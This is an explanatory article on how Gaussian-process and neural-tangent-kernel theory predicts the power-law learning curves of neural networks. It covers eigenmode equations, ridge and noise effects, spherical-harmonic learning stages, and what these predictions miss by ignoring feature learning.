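# Gaussian-process predictions of neural-network learning curves, and what they miss by ignoring feature learning

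## What is a learning curve, and how can a neural network be treated as a Gaussian process?

A learning curve is a graph of how a machine-learning system's error on new examples changes with the size of its training set. For neural networks the curve is often close to a power law, meaning that every tenfold increase in data divides the error by roughly the same factor. Nobody has a general theory that predicts this factor. One approach is to replace the network with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, because theorists can calculate its learning curve. The replacement is exact for an infinitely wide network whose weights are scaled in a particular way, but such a network can't adapt its internal representation to the task. Ignoring this adaptation makes the predicted curve badly wrong on some datasets and has little effect on others.

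### Learning curves and their exponents

A learning curve plots a system's error against n, the number of randomly drawn examples it was trained on, with the error measured on fresh examples from the same source. Because the error depends partly on which training examples were drawn, Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define the curve by the average error over all training sets of size n. They distinguish it from the *training curve*, a plot of error against optimization steps, which many practitioners also call a learning curve.

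A power law has the form

error(n) ≈ C · n^(−β)

Taking logarithms gives log error = log C − β log n, which is a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes. The constant C sets the line's height. The data exponent β sets its slope, and a larger β makes error fall faster. At β = 0.3, ten times the data roughly halves the error, since 10^(−0.3) ≈ 0.5. Lowering C reduces error by the same percentage at every n, while raising β reduces it by a larger percentage as n grows.

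Real curves follow such a line over only part of their range. With very few examples the system does no better than guessing, and with very many the error levels off at a value set by noise in the data. Viering and Loog also collect cases in which more data increases the error, and conclude that no single formula covers all learning curves.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, measured the exponent β in four domains, using about fifty years of GPU time. They trained on subsets that roughly doubled in size over two to three orders of magnitude, and searched for the best model size at each step. Most theory at the time predicted β = 0.5 or β = 1. Nearly all the measured exponents were smaller, and they varied widely between domains. The last two columns of the table are calculated from β.

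| Task | β | Error left after 10× data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, words | 0.066 | 86% | about 36,000× |
| Language modelling, characters | 0.094 | 81% | about 1,600× |
| German–English translation | 0.128 | 74% | about 225× |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% | about 10× |
| Image classification (ImageNet, top-1 error) | 0.309 | 49% | about 9× |

The value of β also depends on the error measure. On ImageNet, it was 0.309 when only the model's first guess counted and 0.488 when any of its first five guesses could be correct.

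Changing the model had much less effect. On word modelling, Hestness and colleagues compared long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) with recurrent highway networks, which have a rather different internal structure, and both gave β within about 1% of 0.0656. Replacing SGD with Adam lowered the error of the character models by about 5% but barely changed the slope (0.0936 against 0.0954). Hestness and colleagues concluded that better architectures shift the curve down without making it steeper.

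Later work supports the finding about domains better than the finding about architectures. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), the data exponent falls steadily as the training data become more complex, from simple word-pair statistics up to natural language. But Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four architectures on the same 34 million molecular samples and got four different values of the exponent β. It was 0.31 for a network with no built-in symmetry, and rose through 0.39 and 0.50 to 0.75 as the architecture encoded the geometry of rotations more fully. Ten times the data leaves 49% of the error in the first of these networks and 18% in the last. Depth can also matter, since in *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025) networks of one or two layers have smaller exponents than networks of three to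 five, and within that deeper range extra layers add little. Architecture can also affect how performance scales with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the transformer's efficiency lead over the LSTM at 7.9-fold for a modest target loss and 29-fold for a more demanding one, while Adam's advantage over SGD looks constant.

The 2017 claim still looks reasonable for language models that resemble each other. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the data exponent from how fast correlations between tokens (words or word fragments) fade with distance and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context grows. Their formula uses no details of the architecture, and it matched GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers on two text collections. They do not expect it to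 hold for shallow networks or kernel methods, which would need too much data to make good use of long contexts.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that today's large language models share a data exponent of about 1/3, and that data and architecture mainly change the constants. They point to the Chinchilla models, whose exponent was 0.28 in the original report and 0.37 in a later refit. These values are not directly comparable with the 2017 exponent of 0.066, because Liu and Gore subtract an irreducible loss before measuring the slope, which raises the exponent. Their evidence comes only from language models, so it gives little reason to discount the molecular result.

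The 2017 comparison included only deep networks, which could all learn their own features. It therefore gives no reason to expect the same slope from a method that cannot learn features, such as a Gaussian process.

### Gaussian processes and kernel regression

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. At any finite set of inputs, the function's values are jointly Gaussian. Their covariances come from a *kernel*, a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. When K(x, x′) is large, the values at x and x′ tend to rise and fall together.

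Take three inputs, A, B and C. Suppose that each value has mean 0 and variance 1, and that K(A, B) = 0.2, K(A, C) = 0.8 and K(B, C) = 0.4. Before any data arrive, the best guess for f(C) is 0. Now observe f(A) = 1 and f(B) = −1. The usual rule for conditioning one Gaussian variable on others gives

f̂(C) = 0.75 · f(A) + 0.25 · f(B) = 0.5

and the variance at C drops from 1 to 0.3. C is more like A than like B, so the label at A gets three times the weight.

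For any number of training points the same rule reads

f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + δI)⁻¹ y

Here K is the table of similarities among the training inputs, k(x) lists the similarities between x and each of them, y lists the labels, I is the identity matrix, and δ is the *ridge*, a regularization strength. With δ = 0 the function passes through every training point. With δ = 0.2 the prediction at C shrinks to 0.4, and the fitted value at A falls from 1 to 0.8. *Kernel regression* uses this formula to make the same prediction as the GP's average, but leaves out the variance.

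The weights 0.75 and 0.25 depend on the inputs and the kernel, but not on the labels. If the labels had been 7 and 12, the formula would have mixed them in the same proportions.

### Two infinite-width limits

Radford Neal found the connection to neural networks in the 1990s. Consider a network with one hidden layer of N neurons:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ aⱼ hⱼ(x), where hⱼ(x) = φ(wⱼ · x)

Each neuron j has incoming weights wⱼ and an outgoing weight aⱼ, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. If all the weights are drawn independently at random, with mean zero and a variance that does not depend on N, the output at any input is a sum of N independent random terms. By the central limit theorem, it becomes Gaussian as N grows, and the outputs at A, B and C become jointly Gaussian. An infinitely wide random network is therefore a GP. Its kernel is the average of h(x)h(x′) over the random incoming weights,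 multiplied by the variance of the outgoing weights. In 2018 Jaehoon Lee and colleagues and, separately, Alexander Matthews and colleagues extended this result to deep networks, where one computes each layer's kernel from that of the layer below. The resulting GP is called the *neural network Gaussian process* (NNGP).

The NNGP makes predictions by conditioning the random function on the labels, as in the three-point example, without gradient descent. This amounts to Bayesian inference over all the network's weights. Training only the output weights on squared error, with the hidden layers frozen at their random values, gives the same average prediction.

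Arthur Jacot and colleagues dealt with gradient descent on all the layers in 2018. A small change in the parameters θ to reduce the error at one input also changes the output at others. How much it does so depends on the overlap between the gradients at the two inputs, and this overlap is the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK):

K(x, x′) = Σₚ (∂f(x)/∂θₚ) · (∂f(x′)/∂θₚ)

For squared error and very small steps, the output at x moves at the rate

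df(x)/dt = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) · (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

where the sum runs over the training examples. This equation holds for a network of any width. In an ordinary network it is not much help, because K changes as the parameters move. Jacot and colleagues showed that at infinite width K no longer depends on the random draw of the weights, and that it stays constant throughout training. The equation then becomes linear and has an exact solution. Averaged over random starts, the trained network is kernel regression with the NTK and zero ridge.

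The two limits share some assumptions and differ in others.

| | NNGP | NTK |
|---|---|---|
| Width | All hidden layers go to infinity, with depth and number of examples fixed | Same |
| Parameter scaling | A factor 1/√N on the sum over N neurons | Same factor, placed outside the trainable weights so that it shrinks their gradients too |
| How the data enter | Bayesian conditioning | Gradient descent on all layers |
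| Loss | Squared error (Gaussian noise) for the exact formula | Squared error for kernel regression |
| Learning rate | Plays no part | Small enough for stability, and independent of width |

Classification usually uses cross-entropy loss, to which the regression formula does not apply. For that case, *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) uses a classifier that separates the classes by the widest margin the NTK allows. The assumption about width is also stronger than it looks, because the theory takes the width N to infinity before varying the number of examples n, whereas a practitioner may train a network a thousand neurons wide on a million examples.

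### Why the hidden features stand still

A counting argument mostly explains why the kernel stays constant. Suppose the one-hidden-layer network, with hidden values hⱼ of order 1, takes one gradient descent step on a single example whose label is above the current output.

1. Before the step, the output is a sum of N terms of size about 1/√N with random signs. Most of them cancel. The sum of N random signs grows only like √N, so the output is of order 1.
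2. The factor 1/√N also appears in the gradient. Each hidden value hⱼ therefore changes by an amount of order 1/√N, and it changes in the direction of the sign of aⱼ.
3. The resulting change in the output from neuron j is aⱼΔhⱼ/√N, which is of order 1/N. Because aⱼ and Δhⱼ have the same sign, every one of these contributions is positive.
4. Nothing cancels this time, so N contributions of order 1/N add up to a change of order 1.

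The output has changed enough to fit the training data, but the individual neurons have hardly changed. Each hidden value shifts by about 1% in a network with 10,000 neurons, and by about 0.1% in one with a million. More training steps don't change this, because the number of steps needed to fit a given training set does not grow with N. The NTK is an average over neurons, so it cannot change by more than order 1/√N either.

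Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, does the same calculation for a three-layer linear network of width n. The hidden representation is a vector of length about √n, and under NTK scaling an update to it has length about 1. Karkada shows that the requirements of stable training leave one free choice, a "richness" r between 0 and 1/2, and that the length of the update grows as n^r. At finite width, behaviour changes smoothly with r. At infinite width, the hidden features stay fixed for every r below 1/2. At r = 1/2, a scaling known as μP, they change by an amount comparable to their own size, so the network learns features even in the infinite-width limit. The derivation is informal and concerns training near the starting point, but Greg Yang and Edward Hu had already proved the corresponding results in 2021.

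In the *lazy regime*, the kernel barely changes during training. In *feature learning*, also known as the rich regime, the network's internal representation changes in directions that depend on the task, and the kernel changes with it. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the kernel then evolves toward the target function, which can greatly reduce the number of training examples needed if the initial kernel suited the task poorly. The regime depends on more than width. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) tunes a separate scale parameter α in its experiments, with large values giving lazy training and small values giving rich training.

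We therefore distinguish three tangent kernels. The infinite-width NTK is computed from a formula. The *empirical NTK* is computed from the gradients of a finite network at initialization, and the *after-kernel* from the gradients of the same network after training. For a wide network in the lazy regime, all three are nearly equal. When a network learns features, the after-kernel differs from the empirical NTK, and the distance between them is one measure of how much the network learned.

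Ordinary networks are probably not at the lazy end of Karkada's scale. The default initialization in software such as PyTorch does not match any value of r on that scale. In his test with a large learning rate, training diverged once the network was wide enough, but it was stable at moderate widths and learning rates. Karkada takes this stability as a hint that standard networks behave more like μP than like the NTK.

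### Fitting anything without learning features

A GP can still fit its training data. If the matrix K is invertible, as it normally is when the training inputs are all different, K⁻¹y exists for any list of labels, whether correct, shuffled or random. The infinite-width NTK is also *universal*, meaning roughly that combinations of its similarity functions can approximate any continuous function. But the labels affect only the coefficients K⁻¹y. The similarities depend on the architecture and the distribution of random weights, so they would be the same for any task on the same inputs.

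This can require a lot of data. In a fully connected network with Gaussian weights, the kernel depends only on the lengths of x and x′ and the angle between them. Suppose that the correct label depends on one coordinate out of a thousand. The kernel usually treats two inputs that differ only in that coordinate as almost identical, and training doesn't change the kernel, so the GP needs many examples to fit the difference. A network that learns features can increase its weights on that coordinate. Because the kernel is universal, the GP also learns to predict the label eventually, and the learning curve measures how many examples it needs.

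*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) recounts an experiment in which Yang and Hu tested whether infinitely wide networks learn features. They trained word2vec, a method that represents words as vectors, and tested the vectors on word analogies. Vectors from the infinite-width NTK scored close to zero, and vectors from μP scored well above that. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* disputes the usual conclusion that networks in the NTK limit learn no features. It argues that hidden neurons are the wrong place to look, and that features defined differently do evolve during lazy training and carry real correlations between data points. The disagreement is partly about what "feature" means. Under either definition the kernel stays fixed, and for a given task and ridge the kernel determines the learning curve.

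A GP prediction of a network's learning curve assumes that theory can predict how the error of kernel regression falls with n, and that the trained network follows the same curve as kernel regression with its NNGP or NTK. Theory calculates the kernel regression curve from the kernel's eigenvalues and the target's alignment with its eigenfunctions, and researchers can check this calculation without training a network. Confirming it is not evidence that the second assumption holds. Cagnetta and colleagues accept that a kernel's spectrum predicts the kernel's own test loss, but find such theories of limited use for language models because those models learn features. When a GP prediction doesn't match a network's measured curve, either assumption may have failed, and running the kernel regression on the same data shows which one did.

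## How is a learning curve calculated from a kernel?

The direct way to measure the learning curve of kernel regression is to draw many training sets, apply the formula to each and average the errors. The theory replaces this with one equation to solve and one sum to compute. The inputs are the kernel's eigenvalues, the target function's coefficients and the ridge. Peter Sollich worked out the central step for Gaussian processes around 1999. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, extended it to arbitrary targets, split the error into parts and used the NTK to apply the result to wide networks.

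### Splitting a kernel into modes

Take any function g and replace its value at each input x by an average of g over the whole data distribution, giving each input x′ the weight K(x, x′). For most functions this changes the shape. For a few special functions, the *eigenfunctions* φᵢ, it only multiplies the function by a number, the *eigenvalue* λᵢ:

average over x′ of K(x, x′) φᵢ(x′) = λᵢ φᵢ(x)

If the inputs are spaced evenly around a circle and the kernel depends only on the angle between them, the eigenfunctions are sines and cosines. With an ordinary smooth kernel, averaging over neighbours barely changes a slow wave but almost cancels a fast one, because its peaks and troughs are close together. Slow waves therefore have larger eigenvalues than fast ones.

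Eigenfunctions are uncorrelated with each other over the data distribution, and by convention each has a mean square of 1. They are the building blocks of both the kernel and the target:

K(x, x′) = Σᵢ λᵢ φᵢ(x) φᵢ(x′)

f(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ φᵢ(x)

An eigenfunction and its eigenvalue together form a *mode*, and modes are usually numbered from the largest eigenvalue down. The squared coefficients vᵢ² add up to the mean square of the target, so vᵢ² measures how much of the target lies in mode i. In the Gaussian-process view, λᵢ is the variance of the coefficient in mode i before any data arrive.

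The modes depend on the data as well as on the kernel. The same NTK has different eigenfunctions on photographs and on random pixels, because the average that defines them runs over different inputs.

### The equations

For n training examples and ridge δ, first solve this equation for the positive number κ:

Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ = n

Then calculate

γ = (1/n) Σᵢ (λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ))²

error(n) = Σᵢ vᵢ² (κ/(λᵢ + κ))² / (1 − γ)

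The error here is the mean squared error for labels without noise. Repeating the calculation for each n gives the whole curve.

The number κ acts as a threshold on the eigenvalues. On average, the learned function's coefficient in mode i is λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) times the target's. This factor is close to 1 when λᵢ is much larger than κ, exactly one half when they are equal, and close to 0 when λᵢ is much smaller. As n grows, κ falls, and modes with smaller eigenvalues pass the threshold.

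Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, call the learned fraction of a mode its "learnability", which is at most one. By the equation for κ, the learnabilities of all the modes add up to the number of training examples, n, minus δ/κ, the reduction due to the ridge. With zero ridge they add up to n for every kernel and every training set, which Simon and colleagues proved without any approximation. A kernel can therefore do better on some functions only by doing worse on others. They also calculated that a new training example raises each mode's learnability in proportion to its learned fraction times its unlearned fraction, so the modes near the threshold gain the most from new data.

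With δ = 0, λᵢ = i^(−2) and 100 examples, the equation gives κ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is about 1/64², so modes up to about number 64 are more than half learned. Those modes take about 50 of the 100 units, and the rest go to the infinite tail of weaker modes in ever smaller amounts. Here γ ≈ 0.50, so dividing by 1 − γ roughly doubles the error.

| Mode | Eigenvalue | Fraction learned | Error due to this mode, as a multiple of vᵢ² |
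|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9998 | 0.0000001 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.001 |
| 64 | 0.00024 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.000025 | 0.09 | 1.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.004 | 1.97 |

Before training, the last column would be 1 in every row, because the best guess is zero everywhere. Training raised the error for modes 200 and 1,000. With zero ridge, the learned function must pass through every label, including the part that comes from mode 1,000. It fits that part mostly by changing the weights of the stronger modes, which together can match mode 1,000 at the training points but not elsewhere.

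The same effect can make a learning curve rise from the very first example. Simon and colleagues show that the error on a target consisting of a single mode increases at first if

λᵢ < Σⱼ λⱼ² / (2(Σⱼ λⱼ + δ))

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.33. Mode 1, with eigenvalue 1, improves immediately, while mode 2, with eigenvalue 0.25, gets worse before it improves.

### Adding one example at a time

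To derive the equations, Sollich asked what changes when one more example arrives. Treat the target's coefficients as unknown quantities, independent at the start, with variances λᵢ. Let G be the table of their variances and covariances after n examples. For a new input x, let φ be the list of values φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on. Conditioning on the label at x changes G to

G − (G φ φᵀ G) / (δ + φᵀ G φ)

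The term φᵀGφ is the remaining variance of the function's value at x. A new example therefore removes more uncertainty where more remains, and a larger ridge reduces the effect of every example.

A learning curve needs the average of this expression over the new input and all the earlier ones. Since φ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, nobody knows how to do the average exactly. Sollich averaged the numerator and the denominator separately, as if the average of a ratio were the ratio of the averages. The average of φφᵀ is the identity matrix, because the eigenfunctions are uncorrelated and have mean square 1. Each example then changes the average of G by about

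− (average of G²) / (δ + t)

where t is the total variance still left in all the modes.

Treating n as a continuous variable turns this into a differential equation. Its solution gives mode i a remaining variance of λᵢκ/(λᵢ + κ), where κ = (δ + t)/n, t is the total remaining variance, δ is the ridge and n is the number of examples. Summing over the modes gives t = Σᵢ λᵢκ/(λᵢ + κ). The definition of κ also gives t = nκ − δ, and equating the two expressions and dividing by κ gives the budget equation. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because the error depends on the average of G², which is larger than the square of the average of G by that factor.

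Sollich and Halees, in *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression*, call the separate averaging and the continuous n "rather drastic" approximations, and were somewhat surprised at how well they worked. In simulations with up to 300 examples, this version came closer to the true curve than any bound then available. It did better when the inputs were spread uniformly than when they followed a bell curve, probably because the denominator uses the average remaining variance. With uniform inputs that variance is about the same everywhere, so averaging loses little, whereas with a bell curve the thinly sampled outskirts stay uncertain for much longer than the centre.

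The result is an estimate that can be too high or too low. According to Viering and Loog, Sollich first thought that two approximations of this kind were an upper and a lower bound on the curve, but he and Halees later found counterexamples.

Other derivations reach the same equations. Bordelon and colleagues also obtained them with the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials. Simon and colleagues started from the budget rule and assumed that the eigenfunction values behave like independent Gaussian variables. This assumption can't be literally true because, for example, the sine and cosine of the same angle on the circle determine each other up to a sign. Simon and colleagues call this part of their argument non-rigorous and support it with experiments.

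### From a spectrum to an exponent

On many datasets, the kernel's eigenvalues and the target's coefficients both fall roughly as power laws, and the equations then give a power law for the error. Suppose λᵢ ∝ i^(−a) and vᵢ² ∝ i^(−b), with a and b both greater than 1, and that the ridge is zero.

1. The sum of learned fractions is proportional to the number of the half-learned mode, where λᵢ = κ. This sum must equal n, so the boundary between learned and unlearned modes lies at a mode number proportional to n. The eigenvalue there gives κ ∝ n^(−a).
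2. As n grows, γ approaches the constant 1 − 1/a. Dividing by 1 − γ therefore multiplies the error by about a and leaves the slope alone.
3. Beyond the boundary the target is mostly unlearned. The coefficients there add up to Σ i^(−b) over all i above a multiple of n, which is proportional to n^(−(b−1)).
4. Below the boundary, each mode leaves an error of about vᵢ²(κ/λᵢ)², which is proportional to κ² i^(2a−b). If b − 1 is less than 2a, most of this sum comes from modes near the boundary, and it again falls as n^(−(b−1)). If b − 1 is greater than 2a, the strongest modes dominate and the sum falls as κ², or n^(−2a).

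The slower of the two rates wins in the long run, so the data exponent is

β = min(b − 1, 2a)

With a = 2 and b = 1.3, β = 0.3, which is close to the exponents Hestness and colleagues measured for speech recognition and ImageNet, though they studied trained networks and used other error measures. For this example, the full equations give an error of 43% of the target's mean square with 100 training examples and 22% with 1,000, so ten times as much data roughly halves the error.

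In this example, a has no effect on β. A kernel whose eigenvalues fall faster has a lower threshold at every n, but the boundary still moves through the list of modes in proportion to n. β depends on how quickly the target's coefficients shrink when listed in order of the kernel's eigenvalues, so two kernels with the same eigenfunctions in a different order can have different exponents on the same task. Feature learning can therefore change β, because a kernel that changes during training can move the target into stronger modes.

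The limit 2a applies only to very smooth targets. For example, when a = 2, b must exceed 5. Bordelon and colleagues missed this case in an early version of their paper and corrected it after Stefano Spigler, Mario Geiger and Matthieu Wyart independently derived the zero-ridge exponents from the same equations.

A fixed positive ridge eventually slows learning. Once n is larger than about δ^(−1/(a−1)), the ridge term dominates the budget and κ ≈ δ/n. The boundary then moves only as n^(1/a), which divides the exponent β by a. With a = 2 and δ = 0.001, β drops from 0.3 to 0.15 at around 1,000 examples, so ten times the data leaves 71% of the error instead of 50%.

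### Label noise

Suppose that each training label contains random noise of variance ε². Simon and colleagues give the error, measured against equally noisy test labels, as

error(n) = [Σᵢ vᵢ² (κ/(λᵢ + κ))² + ε²] / (1 − γ)

Subtracting ε² gives the error against the clean target, which is the noiseless result plus ε²γ/(1 − γ). Noise has exactly the same effect in the formula as a part of the target in modes too weak to learn, because in both cases the learned function has to fit something it can't predict.

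With zero ridge and power-law eigenvalues, γ approaches 1 − 1/a, and the extra error approaches (a − 1)ε², which more data does not remove. For a = 2, the clean error levels off at ε², as large as the noise. The error can grow much larger if the eigenvalues drop sharply just after mode n, because the first n modes then use up the whole budget and γ approaches 1. This causes the peak in the learning curve known as double descent, which a suitable ridge prevents.

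A ridge also lets the learner average out noise. Sollich and Halees describe two regimes for a Gaussian process whose ridge equals the noise variance. At first, each example reduces the uncertainty around it, and the error comes mostly from regions without examples, so noise has little effect. Once the examples have reduced the uncertainty across the whole input space, new ones mainly average out noise, and the error falls more slowly. Sollich and Halees assume that the target is a random draw from the Gaussian process, which makes b equal to a. The exponent is then a − 1 in the early regime and (a − 1)/a in the late one. For a = 2, it falls from 1 to 0.5.

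Jin, Banerjee and Montúfar (2021), in *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression with power-law priors and targets*, proved the late rate for a target that need not come from the Gaussian process. With constant noise and a matching ridge, the error falls with exponent min(a − 1, b − 1)/a, with high probability over the draw of the inputs. Their proof assumes a limit on how fast the eigenfunctions' peaks grow with i, but it does not treat the eigenfunction values as Gaussian, so it supports the exponents more firmly than the derivations above. It does not cover the height of the curve. They also show that if part of the target lies outside all the modes with positive eigenvalues, the error never falls below a constant.

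| Labels and ridge | Exponent β for large n | Value for a = 2, b = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, zero ridge | min(b − 1, 2a) | 0.3 |
| No noise, fixed ridge | min(b − 1, 2a)/a | 0.15 |
| Noise, fixed ridge | min(a − 1, b − 1)/a | 0.15 |
| Noise, zero ridge | 0 (the error levels off) | 0 |

In the last column, noise does not lower the exponent further once there is a ridge, because this target is hard enough that its unlearned modes limit how fast the error falls. For an easier target, with b greater than a, noise would be the limit.

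### Learning stages on a sphere

The exponents apply when the eigenvalues decline smoothly. In one well-understood case, the eigenvalues come in large groups, and the learning curve looks more like a staircase. In this case, the inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions, and the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, as the NTK of a fully connected network does. The eigenfunctions are then *spherical harmonics*, which are polynomials in the input coordinates, sorted by degree. Degree 1 contains the linear functions, degree 2 adds products of two coordinates, and so on.

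Rotating the sphere doesn't change the kernel, so all harmonics of the same degree k share one eigenvalue. When d is large, there are about d^k/k! of these harmonics. The eigenvalues of all the modes add up to the average of K(x, x), which is fixed, so the eigenvalue for degree k can be at most about d^(−k).

Learning the degree-k part of a target requires learning all the harmonics of that degree, because the kernel cannot favour the few present in the target. This takes roughly one example per harmonic. Bordelon and colleagues worked out the limit of large d, with n equal to α·d^ℓ for a whole number ℓ and a constant α. In this limit, the kernel perfectly learns the parts of the target with degree below ℓ and learns nothing of those with degree above ℓ. At degree ℓ, the error falls as 1/α² once α is large.

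In 30 dimensions there are 30 harmonics of degree 1, 464 of degree 2, 4,930 of degree 3 and 40,455 of degree 4. In 1,000 dimensions there are about 500,000 of degree 2 and 167 million of degree 3. Even if the label is a quadratic function of only one of the 1,000 coordinates, the kernel needs on the order of 500,000 examples, though networks that learn features can manage with fewer.

The most extreme case is parity, which is 1 or −1 depending on whether an even or odd number of d binary inputs are on, and is a polynomial of the highest possible degree on those inputs. Simon and colleagues use the budget rule to show that any kernel unchanged by rotations needs at least 2^(d−1)(1 − √E) examples to reach a mean squared error of E, where always guessing zero gives an error of 1. For 31 inputs and E = 0.25, that is over 500 million examples, or a quarter of all possible inputs.

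### Tests on kernels and wide networks

Bordelon and colleagues first compared the equations with kernel regression using the NTK of a four-layer fully connected network, inputs from a sphere, and targets built from the kernel. Averaged over 50 trials, the measured error for each degree of spherical harmonic matched the prediction, and started to fall when n reached the number of harmonics of that degree. With a different kernel and inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution in 20 dimensions, the total error dropped sharply near n = 20 and n = 210, as predicted. A larger ridge smoothed these drops away.

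They then trained real networks by stochastic gradient descent on squared error:

- A two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units learned targets of a single degree in 30 dimensions.
- A four-layer network with 500 units per hidden layer began to learn the degree-2 target only after about 200 examples, and made no progress on the degree-4 target.
- A two-layer network with 8,000 hidden units, on inputs in 25 dimensions, learned to imitate another randomly initialized network, whose output mixes many degrees.

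The predicted curves fit all three well. But these networks used the NTK scaling, and for the two-layer ones the researchers aimed for a width of about ten times the number of examples in the largest training set (500 in the single-degree tests). Such networks should stay near the lazy regime, so the good fit is evidence that the infinite-width limit approximates wide networks well, but it provides little information about networks that learn features.

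For real data, Bordelon and colleagues used 8,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST and the NTK of a three-layer network. The true distribution of digit images is unknown, so they treated these images as the entire distribution. They computed the eigenfunctions by eigendecomposition of the 8,000 × 8,000 matrix of similarities between images, and the target coefficients by projecting the labels onto the eigenfunctions. They then predicted the error on the full set after training on a random subset. The errors of kernel regression and a trained network both followed the predicted curve closely, and the modes with larger eigenvalues improved first.

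This calculation uses all the images, including those outside the training subset, to get the spectrum, and their labels as well to get the coefficients. It tests whether the equations are right, but someone with only the training subset could not have made the prediction. For this reason, Simon and colleagues call the error formula an "omniscient" estimate, a term they take from earlier work. Predicting the curve from simpler statistics of the raw data is a harder problem.

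Simon and colleagues ran similar tests on a circle, on binary inputs, on a sphere and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Their networks had four hidden layers of 500 units each, and the predictions again matched both the networks and NTK regression. In one experiment they varied the width from infinity down to 20 and still found good agreement, so the networks don't always need to be very wide, at least for small training sets and simple targets.

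### A second route through field theory

Cohen, Malka and Ringel (2020), in *Learning curves for deep neural networks*, worked on the same problem in parallel, using methods physicists apply to fluctuating fields. They picture the learned function as an elastic membrane that the training labels pin at scattered points, and the kernel sets how stiff the membrane is between those points. They average over training sets and expand the result in powers of 1/n.

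According to the leading term, the learner recovers a fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + δ/n) of each coefficient. This is the earlier formula with κ = δ/n, which leaves out the contribution t/n from the remaining variance. The approximation fails badly at zero ridge, the case that matters for the NTK, because it implies that a single example is enough to learn everything.

Cohen and colleagues get around this by treating the weak modes as noise. On the sphere, the kernel is a sum of powers of the inner product x · x′. In high dimensions, two random inputs are nearly at right angles, so their inner product is small and its high powers are almost zero. An input's inner product with itself is 1, and so is every power of it. Dropping all powers above some r therefore mainly subtracts a constant from the diagonal of the table of similarities, and adding a ridge of the same size puts the constant back. So kernel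 regression with zero ridge behaves almost like regression with a simpler kernel and a positive ridge, where the expansion works. For the same reason, a part of the target that is too complicated to learn at a given n acts much like label noise.

The predictions were tested on the NTK of a four-layer network, with inputs on a sphere in 50 dimensions and only powers up to 3 kept. With the next term of the expansion included, the predicted curves agreed closely with kernel regression for a quadratic target. They also agreed well for a target with a kink, which no finite polynomial can reproduce.

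The formula can also help choose settings. On a 10-dimensional problem with 1,000 examples, Cohen and colleagues searched for the initial weight and bias variances that minimized the predicted error of a one-hidden-layer network. The search took about 30 seconds, while training a single network took about two and a half hours. The network with the chosen settings had a test error of 0.078, compared with 0.307 for a typical initialization and 0.175 for the best of 21 random choices. The theory ranked the settings correctly but overestimated the error for the chosen ones, predicting 0.110. The method requires knowing how much of the target lies in each degree.

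### Adding training time

All these equations describe a learner that has finished training. Simon and colleagues extend them to unfinished training by using the ridge in place of time, since stopping gradient descent early has nearly the same effect as adding a ridge to kernel regression. Training time corresponds to n/δ. Early in training, κ is about one over the training time, whatever the size of the training set. Curves for different n therefore overlap at first, and each separates from the rest only when its training set becomes the limiting factor. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues reported this pattern in ordinary image classifiers in 2020. Simon and colleagues reproduced it with kernel regression on MNIST, and their equations also predicted when the curves separate.

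Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, model the training process, assuming Gaussian features and allowing random noise in the gradient steps. Each mode approaches its final value at a speed that grows with n times its eigenvalue, so modes with larger eigenvalues are learned earlier as well as more accurately. Slow modes also hold back fast ones through a shared memory term. With infinite training time and no noise, the equations reduce to those for finished training.

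When training steps are noisy, it helps to stop early. The error from unlearned modes keeps falling while random fluctuations in the weights build up, so the test error reaches a minimum and then rises. Kramp and colleagues find that for large systems the best stopping time depends on the noise strength and on how fast the eigenvalues decay, but not on the number of examples. In their simulations, weight decay, which plays the role of the ridge, limited the later rise but had little effect on the minimum.

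## How well does the theory predict kernel learning curves on real data?

The learning-curve equations rest on a Gaussian assumption that real images don't satisfy, so only experiments can show whether the equations work on images. They predict the data exponents of kernel regression on MNIST and CIFAR-10 fairly well if the kernel is first diagonalized on the images. A newer method skips the diagonalization and predicts whole curves from the pixel covariance and a polynomial fit to the labels, though it works better on photographs than on MNIST.

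### Measured exponents on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, turned each dataset into a two-label task, with odd against even digits for MNIST and one group of five classes against the other five for CIFAR-10. Averaged over 400 runs, the exponent β was about 0.4 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. Ten times the data therefore reduces the error to about 40% of its original value on MNIST and 79% on CIFAR-10.

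These values barely changed when Spigler and colleagues replaced the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), with the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), even though the Gaussian kernel is smooth and the Laplace kernel has a cusp at x = x′. Replacing regression with a support vector machine, a classifier fitted to leave a wide margin between the classes, also made little difference. They call this agreement "a fact yet to be explained".

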